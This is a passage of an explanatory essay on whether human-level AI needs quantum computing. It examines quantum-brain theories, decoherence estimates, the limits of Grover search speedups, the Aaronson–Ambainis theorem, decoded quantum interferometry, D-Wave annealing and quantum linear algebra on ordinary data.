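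To show how large that computer might be, Sandberg and Bostrom supposed that each microtubule in the brain stores one qubit. Microtubules are hollow protein tubes, about 24 nanometres wide, that help cells keep their shape. Penrose and Hameroff believe that the brain's quantum computing happens in them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the brain has 10^16 microtubules. A classical computer imitating them would have to track 2^(10^16) amplitudes, a number with about three thousand trillion digits.

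Their inputs do not give 10^16, however. They assumed 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre, an average length of 768.9 micrometres, and neurons that fill one thirtieth of the brain. A brain of 1.4 litres has a volume of 1.4 × 10^15 cubic micrometres, so the number of microtubules should be

(7.1 / 768.9) × (1.4 × 10^15 / 30) ≈ 4 × 10^11

Sandberg and Bostrom's figure follows only if the length is in nanometres and neurons fill the whole brain, rather than one thirtieth of it. The error makes no difference if all the microtubules work as one quantum computer, since even 300 qubits are too many for a classical computer to simulate. It matters in their other scenario, where the microtubules in each cell form a separate quantum computer. They gave each of the brain's 10^11 neurons 130,000 qubits, but the inputs as printed give about four, which a laptop could simulate because they take only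 sixteen amplitudes. If the length is in nanometres and neurons still fill one thirtieth of the brain, each neuron has about 4,000 qubits, again too many to simulate.

Sandberg and Bostrom had a better objection to such calculations. If microtubules had such an enormous capacity, it would be hard to explain why people have large brains, since neurons consume a lot of energy. Human abilities don't suggest that the brain is a quantum computer either. Grabowska and Gunia point out that people are not especially good at the tasks on which quantum computers excel, such as factoring. The brain might use quantum effects for something else, but someone who believes this should be able to say what that is.

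### How long a superposition lasts in the brain

A quantum computation depends on interference, which stops once the surroundings have picked up information about the state. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast it would happen in a neuron. About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of those ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell membrane, about ten nanometres apart. A collision with a single water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on, and one such collision anywhere ruins the whole superposition. If N is the number of ions and Λ is the number of collisions that each undergoes per second, the superposition lasts for about

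τ ≈ 1 / (N × Λ)

With N at a million ions and Λ at roughly 10^14 per second, a neuron's superposition would last about 10^-20 seconds, while firing takes at least 10^-4 seconds. Even if a neuron could fire with a single ion, it would lose its superposition within about 10^-14 seconds.

Tegmark also considered an electrical disturbance that travels along a microtubule and might be in two places at once. He calculated that the influence of the nearest ion alone would destroy this superposition in about 10^-13 seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, which is more than ten orders of magnitude longer. He concluded that there was "nothing fundamentally wrong" with modelling the brain as a classical neural network.

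Hagan and colleagues accepted the result for firing neurons, which play no part in Penrose and Hameroff's theory, but rejected the one for microtubules. In the theory, the superposition is between two shapes of a protein, not two positions of a travelling disturbance. They made three changes to Tegmark's calculation:

- They reduced the distance between the two superposed states from 24 nanometres to roughly the width of an atomic nucleus, about seven orders of magnitude less.
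- They treated the protein as a dipole, with positive and negative ends, instead of as a net charge.
- They allowed for the way in which water and other material in the cell weaken electric forces.

The superposition then lasted 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They raised this estimate to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds by supposing that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and keeps the nearby water in an orderly arrangement that shields the microtubules.

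Most of the first increase comes from the much smaller distance. Two states that barely differ disturb their surroundings less, but the rest of the neuron would also be less able to respond differently to them. The second increase depends on shielding that Hagan and colleagues inferred from the behaviour of gels and water, without measuring a superposition in a microtubule.

They also complained that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions shorter-lived as the temperature falls, whereas real quantum devices work best when cold. But they acknowledged that their own revised formula behaves the same way, so any doubt this casts on his estimate of 10^-13 seconds also applies to their 10^-5. The brain is about 310 degrees above absolute zero, and a formula's failure near absolute zero doesn't show how wrong it is at body temperature.

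Another recalculation, *Quantum Models of Mind*, gives decoherence times of 10^-9 seconds for one kind of disturbance to microtubules and 10^-16 seconds for another. Published estimates for microtubules differ by as much as fifteen orders of magnitude, and further calculation is unlikely to settle the question without measurements. The experience of engineers favours Tegmark, since brains are warm and wet. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) points out that people who build quantum computers shield their devices and cool them strongly, and decoherence is still their main obstacle.

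Even the longest estimate falls slightly short of what the theory needs. Hagan and colleagues calculate that a billion of the microtubules' proteins would have to stay in superposition for half a second before gravity made them collapse. Larger groups collapse sooner, so collapse after a tenth of a second would take about five billion proteins, all undisturbed. To compute, the proteins would also have to carry out the right gates in the right order, correct their errors and pass the result to the neuron. Hagan and colleagues suggest that error correction might run in spirals around the microtubule, but they have no evidence that it does.

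Stapp (2000), in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, replied to Tegmark differently, giving decoherence an essential and constructive role in a quantum theory of the brain. Such a theory can be consistent with Tegmark's estimates, but it gives no reason to think that AI needs a quantum computer, because quantum speedups come from interference, which decoherence destroys.

### Quantum effects in living tissue

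Living tissue shows quantum effects. Hagan and colleagues mention the retina, which can respond to single photons. But transistors also depend on quantum physics, and they compute with ordinary bits. To show that the brain is a quantum computer, an experiment would have to find many qubits whose amplitudes interfere in a controlled way.

Spiropulu and Neven mention early data, unpublished when they wrote in 2026, in which isotopes of xenon differed in strength as anaesthetics. Isotopes of an element have almost the same chemistry but differ in the mass of the nucleus and sometimes in its spin, a quantum property. If other laboratories confirm the result, it will suggest that ordinary chemistry does not fully explain how xenon causes unconsciousness. It will not show that neurons compute with qubits, because a nucleus can affect a chemical process without any gates or algorithm.

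### What AI on classical chips has done

The strongest evidence comes from AI. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

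Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so someone who believes in quantum minds could say that a human brain supplied the crucial insight. It is harder to say this about the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, which the company's researchers then confirmed, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

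Recursive self-improvement depends more directly on skill at AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts. The model and the experts designed experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran, and drew conclusions. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

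All these systems run on classical chips. Their results refute the idea that a classical computer would be hopelessly slow at human-level thinking, at least in mathematics and in choosing AI experiments. Classical AI is still slow at factoring large numbers, but so are people, so human-level AI doesn't need to factor them quickly.

The results are less decisive against Penrose. A computer that went through every possible Lean proof would eventually reach a proof of any theorem that has one, so an algorithm could always have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, given enough time. Penrose could say that Claude found one without understanding it, but that would mean mathematics at the highest level does not require understanding in his sense, and it is hard to see why AI research would require it.

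### What remains open about consciousness

None of this shows whether Claude is conscious. Tegmark thought consciousness had to be classical if different patterns of firing neurons correspond to different experiences, because any quantum process that helped create an experience would have to interact with those neurons and would then decohere along with them. Hagan and colleagues answered that Tegmark had labelled part of the brain as the subject of experience without explaining why that part has experiences. They think quantum coherence might explain how many separate events in the brain form a single experience. Pearce's doubts about classical computers also concern this unity. Spiropulu and Neven mention a newer proposal, that a moment of consciousness arises whenever a superposition forms.

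If a theory of this kind is right, a classical AI might do all the research that an intelligence explosion requires without experiencing anything. The early writers' premise would still be true, because it concerns only what the AI can do.

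## Quantum speedups for search and optimisation

The early writers' second premise was that quantum algorithms speed up few of the tasks that make up AI. Search is a good test of this premise, because much of AI involves looking through possibilities. A planner looks for actions that reach a goal, a theorem prover looks for steps that lead to a theorem, and a training run looks for weights that make few errors. The most widely applicable quantum speedup is also for search, and comes from an algorithm that the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996. The speedup is quadratic, which is the most that one LessWrong participant expected in 2014 for most machine-learning tasks.

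### How Grover's algorithm works

Suppose exactly one of N candidates is right and the only way to find it is to test them. A classical computer needs about N/2 tests on average and N at worst. Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√N queries, each running the test once on a superposition of all the candidates.

The algorithm first gives every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√N. It then repeats two operations, which *QGCL* (2026) describes as an oracle followed by an inversion about the mean. The oracle is a circuit that runs the test and flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude. Someone can build it without knowing the answer, just as they can check a completed sudoku without having solved it. The inversion replaces each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the mean amplitude.

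With four candidates, one round is enough:

| Stage | Amplitude of the right candidate | Amplitude of each wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the oracle | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the inversion (m = 1/4) | 1 | 0 |

Larger searches take more rounds because one flipped sign barely changes the average. With about a million candidates (2^20), each amplitude starts at 1/1,024. The first round raises the right candidate's amplitude to about 3/1,024, and the next few rounds add about 2/1,024 each. After k rounds the amplitude is sin((2k+1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N. It is closest to 1 when (2k+1)θ is about π/2, so for large N, k should be about (π/4)√N. For a million candidates that is 804 rounds, compared with half a million classical tests on average. With more rounds the amplitude falls again, and it is back near zero after about 1,600.

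The square root appears because the algorithm builds up an amplitude instead of a probability. Each early round adds about 2/√N to the amplitude, so the amplitude gets close to 1 after roughly √N rounds. Each classical test adds only 1/N to the probability of having found the answer.

### Why no quantum algorithm does better

Grover's algorithm assumes nothing about the candidates except that a test exists, so it is widely applicable. But assuming so little also limits what any algorithm can achieve. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1997 that a quadratic speedup is the best possible for unstructured search (recounted in Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*).

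The standard argument compares two runs of the same algorithm, one in which no candidate passes the test and one in which only candidate x passes. The runs can differ only because of the amplitude that the algorithm places on x when it makes a query. The squared amplitudes in each query add up to at most 1, so over T queries there must be some candidate whose squared amplitudes total no more than T/N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that candidate's plain amplitudes then total at most

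√T × √(T/N) = T/√N

If T is much smaller than √N, this total is tiny and the two runs end in almost the same state, so no measurement can reliably show whether the candidate passed.

Adding more quantum computers also helps less than adding classical ones. If k quantum computers split the N candidates equally, each needs about (π/4)√(N/k) queries, so they finish √k times sooner than one machine, whereas k classical computers finish k times sooner. A hundred machines give a tenfold speedup if they are quantum and a hundredfold speedup if they are classical. Grover's algorithm works best in one long run because each round builds on the amplitude from earlier rounds, and splitting the search replaces that run with several shorter ones.

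### When a quadratic speedup saves time

Fewer queries save time only if each query is fast enough. McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues (2025), in *The Fast for the Curious*, report that proposed fault-tolerant quantum computers would perform thousands to millions of logical operations per second in sequence, while classical processors run at billions of cycles per second. Error correction causes much of this gap. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated that a superconducting machine would need about 170 microseconds for one Toffoli gate, which quantum computers use for ordinary logic. Most of that time goes to preparing a special state the gate requires, which takes about 165 rounds of error correction at a microsecond each. A comparable classical circuit takes well under a nanosecond.

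Babbush and colleagues worked out how long a job must be before the quantum computer wins. Let a quantum query take t_q and a classical query take t_c, and let P classical processors share the work perfectly. With a quadratic speedup, a job that takes M quantum queries takes M² classical ones. The two sides finish together when

M · t_q = M² · t_c / P

which gives M = P · t_q / t_c and a crossover time of

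T = P · t_q² / t_c

If t_q is 1 millisecond and t_c is 10 nanoseconds, the crossover time against one classical processor is 100 seconds. It rises to about 12 days against 10,000 processors and about three years against a million. The classical processors finish any shorter job first. When k quantum computers share the search, the crossover time becomes (P/k) · t_q² / t_c, so it depends on the number of classical processors per quantum computer.

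For a speedup of degree d, meaning that the classical computer needs M^d queries, the formula is

T = t_q · (P · t_q / t_c)^(1/(d−1))

With the same query times, higher degrees make an enormous difference:

| Classical processors | Quadratic (d = 2) | Cubic (d = 3) | Quartic (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 32 seconds | 1 second |
| 1,000,000 | 3 years | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |

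A millisecond per query is optimistic, since Babbush and colleagues thought a useful query would take at least about 17 milliseconds. They also studied simulated annealing, a common optimisation method that tries random changes and gradually accepts fewer of those that make the solution worse. For a 512-variable problem, they estimated 440 milliseconds per quantum step and 7 nanoseconds per classical step. With a quadratic speedup, a quantum computer would then take 320 days to break even with one classical processor, or 880 years if parallel processors made the classical computation a thousand times faster. With a quartic speedup, it would break even in under five hours, even if parallel processors made the classical computation a million times faster.

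Because t_q is squared in the quadratic case, making Toffoli gates a hundred times faster would cut the 880 years to 32 days. Babbush and colleagues thought a thousandfold improvement would probably require a significant breakthrough. The 2025 workshop report *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* likewise considers it unlikely that current quantum technology will overtake classical computers in operations per second.

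### When the test is a neural network

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, instead set a deadline of about two weeks and asked how much work each query could involve. Their hypothetical quantum computer had 10,000 logical qubits and took 10 microseconds per gate. They compared it with a single classical chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor from 2020. With a quadratic speedup, each query could involve at most 68 operations on single bits, or a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication. A quartic speedup allowed 2.8 million multiplications.

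These limits are especially severe for AI, because an AI search often uses a neural network to judge how promising each candidate is. If a small network does a billion multiplications per candidate, then at the rates Hoefler and colleagues assumed, the classical chip would take about two microseconds per candidate and the quantum computer about 26 hours. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer would take about 160 million years to break even. Even with a quartic speedup, it would take 11 years to break even against only one classical chip.

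Hoefler and colleagues assumed that each test splits into many operations that a chip can do at once. They acknowledged that a strictly sequential test would favour the quantum computer. In that extreme case, a quadratic speedup would allow several thousand multiplications per query. Neural networks do not fit this case because their matrix multiplications are highly parallel.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

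Later research has not made the quadratic speedup look more useful. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) excluded quadratic speedups from *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, their catalogue of promising quantum applications, because they expect error correction to cancel most of the benefit. Their team included researchers from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so some people within the industry share this doubt.

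One well-studied test case is k-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause contains k variables. Programs that check software and prove theorems use k-SAT solvers. *From Leaves to Clusters* (2026) estimates that running Grover's algorithm on random 7-SAT with 80 variables would require about 2.7 × 10^17 layers of gates. At a microsecond per layer, that would take more than 8,000 years.

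A method that combines a trained quantum circuit with a generalised form of Grover's algorithm does better. Kammerlander and colleagues report that its running time on random 8-SAT grows as 1.11^n, compared with 1.25^n for a leading classical heuristic. They cite a crossover time of about 15 hours at 179 variables, on a machine with 74 million physical qubits. Since 1.25 is about 1.11 to the power 2.1, the speedup is only slightly better than quadratic. The growth rates come partly from extrapolation, and the instances are random and chosen to be hard. Industrial SAT problems usually have structure that specialised classical solvers can exploit.

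Other estimates are more optimistic. *Regularized Warm-Started Quantum Approximate Optimization and Conditions for Surpassing Classical Solvers* (2026) considers Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. It puts the crossover at 3,000 nodes and under 0.2 seconds, with fewer than 1.3 million physical qubits. It compares the estimated running time of a quantum heuristic with the time classical heuristics take to find equally good solutions on average. This doesn't establish a speedup over every classical method, and a better classical heuristic could move the crossover.

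*Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (Incudini and Mazzola, 2026) reduced an estimated crossover time from about 1,000 years to less than a day. The task was to draw random samples from a model of interacting magnetic spins, with low-energy arrangements more likely to appear. Classical programs do this by proposing changes to the arrangement and accepting or rejecting each one. Incudini and Mazzola let the quantum computer generate the proposals too, which appears to give a sixth-degree speedup in the number of steps. But they extrapolated that speedup from simulations of at most ten spins, assumed very fast hardware, and compared their method only with classical programs of the same general kind.

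These estimates show that quantum optimisation might become useful, but only where the speedup is better than quadratic or the rival classical method is weak.

### Structure helps classical computers too

Grover's algorithm is faster than blind search, but classical programs already avoid blind search whenever they can. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. Grover's algorithm would reduce the search to about 2^(8 billion) queries, which is still far too many to run. Ordinary training succeeds because it uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight.

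Planning problems also have structure that classical algorithms can exploit. *On Multi-Constrained Path Finding utilizing Grover Search and Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) compares quantum search with dynamic programming, a classical method that solves each subproblem once and reuses the result. On the largest example it lists for Grover's algorithm, the quantum circuit needs about 442,000 Toffoli gates, while dynamic programming creates 18,754 partial solutions. At 170 microseconds per gate, the quantum search would take about 75 seconds. A classical processor that handled one partial solution per microsecond would take about 0.02 seconds.

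A quantum computer can also speed up parts of a cleverer classical method. In *Super-Quadratic Quantum Speedups for Combinatorial Optimization via Tilted Walks*, Ozgul and Chakrabarti (2026) point out that the standard ways of doing this give at most a quadratic speedup over the original method. Some quantum algorithms had appeared to do better by first steering amplitude towards good solutions. In April 2026, however, Le Gall and Tamaki found a faster classical algorithm for two families of problems, which reduced the advantage of those quantum algorithms to less than quadratic. Ozgul and Chakrabarti then designed a quantum algorithm with a better-than-quadratic speedup over the new classical one.

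The best-supported quartic speedups are for planted inference, the task of finding a faint pattern hidden in random noise. One example is tensor principal component analysis, where the pattern shows up only in relationships among three or more variables. A leading classical method takes time of about n^ℓ, where ℓ grows as the pattern gets fainter, and the quantum version takes about n^(ℓ/4), ignoring smaller factors. This task is closer to machine learning than factoring is. But Kammerlander and colleagues note that the speedup does not apply to ordinary principal component analysis, which looks for relationships between pairs of variables and which classical computers already do efficiently. They also say it is unclear whether the speedup would survive in real data, which may be sparse or contain several patterns. For a related problem, a recent classical algorithm is quadratically faster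 than earlier classical methods in some cases, which reduces the quantum advantage in those cases.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Someone might still discover a much better quantum algorithm for ordinary problems. In 2008 Aaronson proposed a conjecture that would restrict this possibility, and he published it with Andris Ambainis in 2011. Swayne's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1. A classical query opens one box, while a quantum query can act on many boxes in superposition without revealing all their contents.

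Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries and then answers yes or no. The conjecture implies that a classical algorithm can estimate the probability that it answers yes, on most random inputs, with a number of queries that grows only as a fixed power of T. Exponential savings in queries on yes-or-no problems would then require special inputs, such as the repeating patterns that Shor's algorithm uses.

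Turturean's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (November 2026) proves the conjecture with an argument found by an AI system. Mathematicians had reason to check it carefully, since Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* had welcomed an earlier proof whose authors soon withdrew it because of an apparently fatal flaw. A computer has checked the new proof in Lean, and *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another proof.

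The proof concerns polynomials, because the probability that a T-query quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in this probability when the bit flips. Turturean proved that a polynomial of degree d with variance v across inputs has at least one bit with an influence of (v/d)^7 or more. A classical algorithm can therefore read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly change the polynomial's value.

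The proof that an influential bit must exist assigns a weight to each bit of every input. Changing the probability by a given amount requires flipping bits whose weights add up to at least that amount. For a polynomial of degree d, the weights can be chosen so that their total on each input is at most a constant times d². Turturean showed that when the total is this small for every input, at least one bit must have substantial influence.

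The resulting classical algorithm needs at most

(4T)^8 · ε^(−14) · δ^(−8)

queries, where ε is the error allowed in the estimated probability and δ is the fraction of inputs on which the estimate may fail. For ten quantum queries, with ε and δ both at 0.1, this comes to about 7 × 10^34. The bound rules out an exponential saving but leaves room for a large polynomial one, so it does not show that quartic speedups are impossible.

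The theorem has three other important limits:

- **It counts reads, not running time.** A computer can read all of a 2,048-bit number almost instantly, and the difficulty lies in factoring it. Much of AI's work is also computation on data that the machine has already read.
- **It covers only yes-or-no answers.** Blanc and colleagues point out that the equivalent claim for search problems is false. Yamakawa and Zhandry constructed a search problem on a random input that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer queries than any classical one.
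- **It covers most random inputs, not every input.** *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) helps to extend it to some other distributions, such as bits that are 1 more often than 0, but these inputs are still random.

The last limit does not cover real AI problems, because they are not random. Language has grammar, photographs have edges and objects, and mathematical proofs reuse earlier results. If quantum speedups require structure, AI problems have plenty of it, and the theorem does not rule out an exponential speedup on such data.

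But a quantum computer needs structure that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel. The known examples are mostly algebraic, such as a function that repeats exactly. Patterns in language are full of exceptions, and classical neural networks already learn them well. Kammerlander and colleagues say that starting with a practical problem and looking for a quantum algorithm seldom works, because most practical problems lack the structure. They are drawing on experience rather than a proof, so the second premise is well supported for known algorithms, but a new algorithm could overturn it.

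### Decoded quantum interferometry

*Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2024) introduced decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), the strongest recent candidate for a large speedup in optimisation. DQI searches for an answer that satisfies as many constraints as possible. In a simple case, the constraints are a long list of equations about bits, such as "x1 + x4 + x7 is odd", that cannot all be true together.

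1. The quantum computer prepares a superposition of small sets of equations.
2. It gives each set a plus or minus sign that depends on whether its equations call for odd or even sums.
3. It adds up the equations in each set and records which variables remain.
4. It works out the set from that record and erases the set, because any leftover trace would prevent interference.
5. It applies a Hadamard gate to each remaining qubit, so that the amplitudes reinforce one another on answers that satisfy many equations.

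Erasing the set is the hard part. It amounts to decoding an error-correcting code, or working out which errors corrupted a message. The more errors the decoder can correct, the more likely the final measurement is to give a good answer. DQI therefore works well on problems whose corresponding codes have efficient decoders.

Jordan and colleagues' best example is optimal polynomial intersection. Each of many points has a set of allowed values, and the task is to find a polynomial of limited degree that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If half the values are allowed at each point and there are ten points for every coefficient, a random polynomial takes an allowed value at 50% of the points. The best efficient classical algorithm they found reaches 55%, and DQI reaches about 72%.

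No one has proved that classical computers can't match this on the ordinary version of the problem. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2026) proves an advantage for a variant in which the allowed values are random and an algorithm can learn about them only through queries. A real problem comes with a description that a classical algorithm could exploit, so the proof doesn't settle the ordinary case.

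The results are less impressive on problems with little algebraic structure. Jordan and colleagues designed 50,000 equations about bits to suit DQI and calculated that DQI would satisfy at least 83.1% of them. Simulated annealing needed 73 hours on five processor cores to do as well. But a classical program they wrote specifically for these equations satisfied 88% in seven minutes on one core.

Optimal polynomial intersection and machine learning both involve fitting a curve to data, but machine learning depends on small errors being better than large ones. In optimal polynomial intersection, which uses arithmetic modulo a prime, a value is either allowed or not, and one close to an allowed value is no better than any other disallowed value. Kammerlander and colleagues list coding theory and cryptography as the areas where the problem arises.

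*On Multi-Constrained Path Finding utilizing Grover Search and Decoded Quantum Interferometry* also tests DQI on planning. In one small example, the six best routes make up 71.4% of DQI's samples, compared with 24% under random sampling. The 24% figure implies that there are only about 25 possible routes, which a classical computer could list immediately. The paper acknowledges that comparisons at such sizes reveal little.

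### Quantum annealing and D-Wave

DQI needs a fault-tolerant quantum computer, but D-Wave's machines have been running a different method, quantum annealing, since before the 2009 Singularity Summit. Quantum annealing is based on adiabatic optimisation, which *Decoded Quantum Interferometry Under Noise* (2025) describes as gradually changing a physical system until its lowest-energy state represents the best solution. The machine starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple system. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the machine, it stays in the lowest-energy state and ends with the answer. For hard problems, the change may have to be exponentially slow, and noise disturbs real machines.

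In December 2009 Neven's team at Google announced that it had used a D-Wave chip to train a program to recognise cars in photographs. The team started with many weak detectors, each only somewhat better than guessing, and gave each one a bit that determined whether it was included. The chip searched for a combination that made few mistakes and used few detectors. Neven reported that the result was better than detectors the team had trained with classical solvers in Google's data centres. This did not demonstrate a quantum speedup, because other classical solvers might have done better. Neven also acknowledged that physicists were still investigating whether the chip showed the desired quantum behaviour.

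Later tests compared speeds more carefully. *Defining and Detecting Quantum Speedup* (Rønnow et al., 2014) found no evidence of a speedup across the whole set of random problems run on a 503-qubit D-Wave machine. *What Is the Computational Value of Finite-Range Tunneling?* (Denchev et al., 2016) reported that a newer machine was about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing on one processor core, on problems designed to have tall, narrow energy barriers. A quantum system can tunnel through such barriers, but simulated annealing struggles to climb over them. The paper also noted that other classical algorithms could solve most such problems about as quickly as the D-Wave machine.

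The best evidence for annealing came in 2025. In *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, Munoz-Bauza and Lidar compared a D-Wave machine using a form of error suppression with a leading classical heuristic. The annealer's running time grew more slowly with problem size than the heuristic's when the goal was only to get within about 1% of the lowest possible energy. The test used random problems designed to fit the chip's pattern of connections. Most practical problems, including the choice of detectors in Google's 2009 experiment, do not fit this pattern and take extra qubits to represent.

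## Quantum linear algebra on ordinary data

The early writers' second premise was that quantum algorithms speed up few of the tasks AI consists of. Because today's AI spends most of its computing power on multiplying matrices, that premise depends even more on linear algebra than on search. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) seemed to count against it by promising an exponential speedup for linear algebra. The paper showed that a quantum computer can, in a limited sense, solve N equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N. Researchers soon built on this algorithm to propose exponential speedups for classification, clustering and other machine-learning tasks.

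### The Harrow–Hassidim–Lloyd algorithm

A linear system has the form Ax = b, where A is a known N by N matrix, b is a known list of N numbers and x is the unknown list. Fitting a line to data by least squares means solving such a system.

The algorithm takes a quantum state whose amplitudes are the entries of b, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. It also needs a fast way to look up the nonzero entries in any row of A. It outputs another quantum state, of about log₂N qubits, whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x.

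In between, it uses A's eigenvectors, the lists that A only stretches or shrinks. If A multiplies an eigenvector by a number λ, its eigenvalue, undoing A divides the eigenvector by λ. Suppose A has rows (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), and b = (1, 0). The eigenvectors are u = (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and v = (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/2.

1. The computer starts in the state b, which equals (u + v)/√2.
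2. It runs a physical process defined by A for a superposition of different times, which lets it write each eigenvector's eigenvalue into some extra qubits.
3. It rotates one more qubit so that the amplitude for reading 1 is proportional to 1/λ. Here that amplitude is 1/2 for u and 1 for v.
4. It erases the eigenvalues and measures the rotated qubit. If the result is 1, u and v now have amplitudes in the ratio 1 to 2, as they should. If the result is 0, the attempt has failed. In this example it succeeds five times in eight.

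The final state is (3, −1)/√10, which is proportional to the true solution, (3/2, −1/2). But measuring the state gives only a position, the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time.

Ignoring smaller factors, the number of steps is about

log(N) · s² · κ² / ε

Here s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, and ε is the error allowed in the final state. The condition number κ is the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, ignoring signs. κ matters because dividing by a tiny eigenvalue magnifies errors and makes the fourth step fail more often. A good classical method, conjugate gradients, takes about N · s · √κ · log(1/ε) steps on suitable matrices.

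For a billion equations with ten nonzero entries per row and an allowed error of 0.01, the formulas give:

| κ | Quantum steps | Classical steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^7 | 1.5 × 10^11 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^12 |

At a million quantum steps and a billion classical steps per second, the quantum computer takes 30 seconds on the first row, while one classical processor takes 150 seconds. The quantum computer is slower in the other rows. Later algorithms reduced the dependence on s, κ and ε, according to the survey *Quantum Linear System Solvers* (2024), so these figures somewhat understate the performance of the best current quantum methods.

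The exponential speedup is probably real for some linear systems. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be rewritten as a sparse linear system. A classical algorithm that always matched their quantum algorithm could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently, and experts strongly doubt that this is possible. But a system that encodes Shor's algorithm, for example, looks nothing like the data people want to analyse.

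### Aaronson's four conditions

Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay that Nature Physics published in 2015 as *Read the fine print*, listed four conditions that an application must meet to keep the exponential speedup:

1. **Loading.** The computer must be able to put b into its amplitudes quickly. If this takes a number of steps that grows as a power of N, the exponential speedup has gone before the algorithm begins.
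2. **Sparsity.** A must have few nonzero entries in each row, or some other structure that makes the process in the second step easy to run.
3. **Conditioning.** κ must stay small as N grows.
4. **Readout.** The user must want only a summary of x, such as the positions of any very large entries or its similarity to another list.

At the time, Aaronson knew of only one attempt to work through an application from start to finish. Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse had proposed calculating how a smooth object scatters radio waves. The computer could work out the entries of A and b from a formula for the object's shape, so it had no data to load, and the user needed only a few properties of the solution. Even then, the three researchers could not rule out an equally fast classical algorithm for the same restricted task.

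Ordinary data, such as the text of the internet or a collection of photographs, are less convenient because no formula generates them, so a computer has to load them. The weight matrices of large language models are usually dense, with thousands of nonzero entries per row. If every entry of A is nonzero, s equals N and the original quantum algorithm takes more steps than conjugate gradients. Training also produces a long answer, consisting of billions of weights.

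### A billion numbers in thirty qubits

Thirty qubits have 2^30 amplitudes, or about 1.07 billion, so they have room for a billion numbers. The numbers start out in ordinary memory, and the quantum state depends on all of them. Without a special memory device, the computer has to read them one by one, which takes about 17 minutes for each copy of the state at a million reads per second. A classical processor can go through a billion numbers in about a second.

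Getting the numbers back out takes far longer. Each measurement gives one position in the list, with probability proportional to the square of the number there, so repeated measurements gradually reveal the numbers' sizes. But if the list holds a billion numbers of similar size, a billion measurements show each position only about once on average. Estimating every position's probability to within about 10% takes roughly a hundred billion measurements, and these still don't reveal which numbers are negative.

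Every measurement needs a fresh copy of the state. At 17 minutes per copy, even a billion measurements would take more than 30,000 years.

### Quantum random access memory

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) is a proposed device for loading data quickly. Given a superposition of addresses, it would return the number stored at each address in the same superposition. In the best-known design, a query passes through a branching tree of switches. A tree for a billion numbers has thirty levels, so a query takes about thirty steps instead of a billion. But *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021) points out that the number of extra qubits grows in proportion to the number of stored items. Storing a billion numbers would therefore take about a billion extra qubits, even if the computation itself used only thirty.

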